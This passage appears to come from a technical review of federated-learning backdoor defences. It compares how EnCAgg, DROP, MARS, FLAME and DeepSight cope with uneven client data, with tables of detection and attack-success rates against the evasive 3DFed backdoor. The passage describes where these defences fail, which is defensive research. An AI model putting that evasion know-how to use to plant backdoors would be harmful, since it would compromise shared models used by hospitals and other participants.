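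*EnCAgg* has outside information, but only about known clients. If they all belong to the other 90 hospitals, it will probably reject the distant ten in both cases. If the two known clients that set the radius belong to the ten, it may accept that cluster and reject the 90. It therefore depends on the known clients representing the honest population.

Under *DROP*, ten hospitals that stay in the smaller group for 50 rounds look like persistent attackers. All 50 judgements rest on the same fact, that these hospitals differ from the rest, so repetition can correct the server's random mistakes but not one it makes every round.

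Checks by other clients bring in new data. If some of those clients treat the same disease, they could settle the question by testing whether the ten models help with their own patients. If only the ten hospitals have such patients, the server has to either trust those hospitals or ask others that cannot judge.

### Tests on uneven data

*MARS* has the best results on uneven data. Its tests on CIFAR-10 used 3DFed, the attack that gives each malicious update its own noise, with four attackers among 20 clients in each round. Each cell gives the share of attackers caught, then the share of honest clients wrongly rejected:

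| Dirichlet α | *FLAME* | *DeepSight* | *MARS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% / 56.3% | 0% / 43.8% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% / 56.3% | 0% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% / 55.6% | 0% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% |
| 10 | 100% / 31.3% | 0% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% |

The figures for *FLAME* are again consistent with a filter that accepts its minimum of 11 clients. When the data was split nearly evenly, all 11 were honest. At α = 0.2 and 0.5, the 11 were the four attackers and seven honest clients.

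*DeepSight* caught no attackers at any setting, so uneven data cannot be the main reason for its failure here. 3DFed is designed to evade defences, and *DeepSight*'s filter had already missed subtle backdoors in Rieger and colleagues' tests.

*DROP* was much more sensitive to uneven data. Syros and colleagues used their subtlest attack on CIFAR-10 and measured these success rates:

| Client data | No defence | *DROP* |
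|---|---|---|
| IID | 85.5% | 1.3% |
| Dirichlet, α = 100 | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 94.7% | 88.7% |

The defence mostly failed even at α = 100, where the clients' data is close to IID. It did better on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time at α = 1.

*EnCAgg* says its method handles differences between clients' data but does not state how it divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the clients. The method's strong results when 60% of clients are attackers therefore do not show how well it works when data is very uneven across clients.

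None of these experiments uses α = 0.1 or below, where many clients hold only one or two classes. *MARS* succeeded at α = 0.2, which is encouraging, but it tested the no-attack threshold and attackers who suppress their scores at the milder setting of α = 0.9. With more uneven data, honest clients' scores could differ by more than the default threshold of 0.03, and the server would then reject one of two honest groups.
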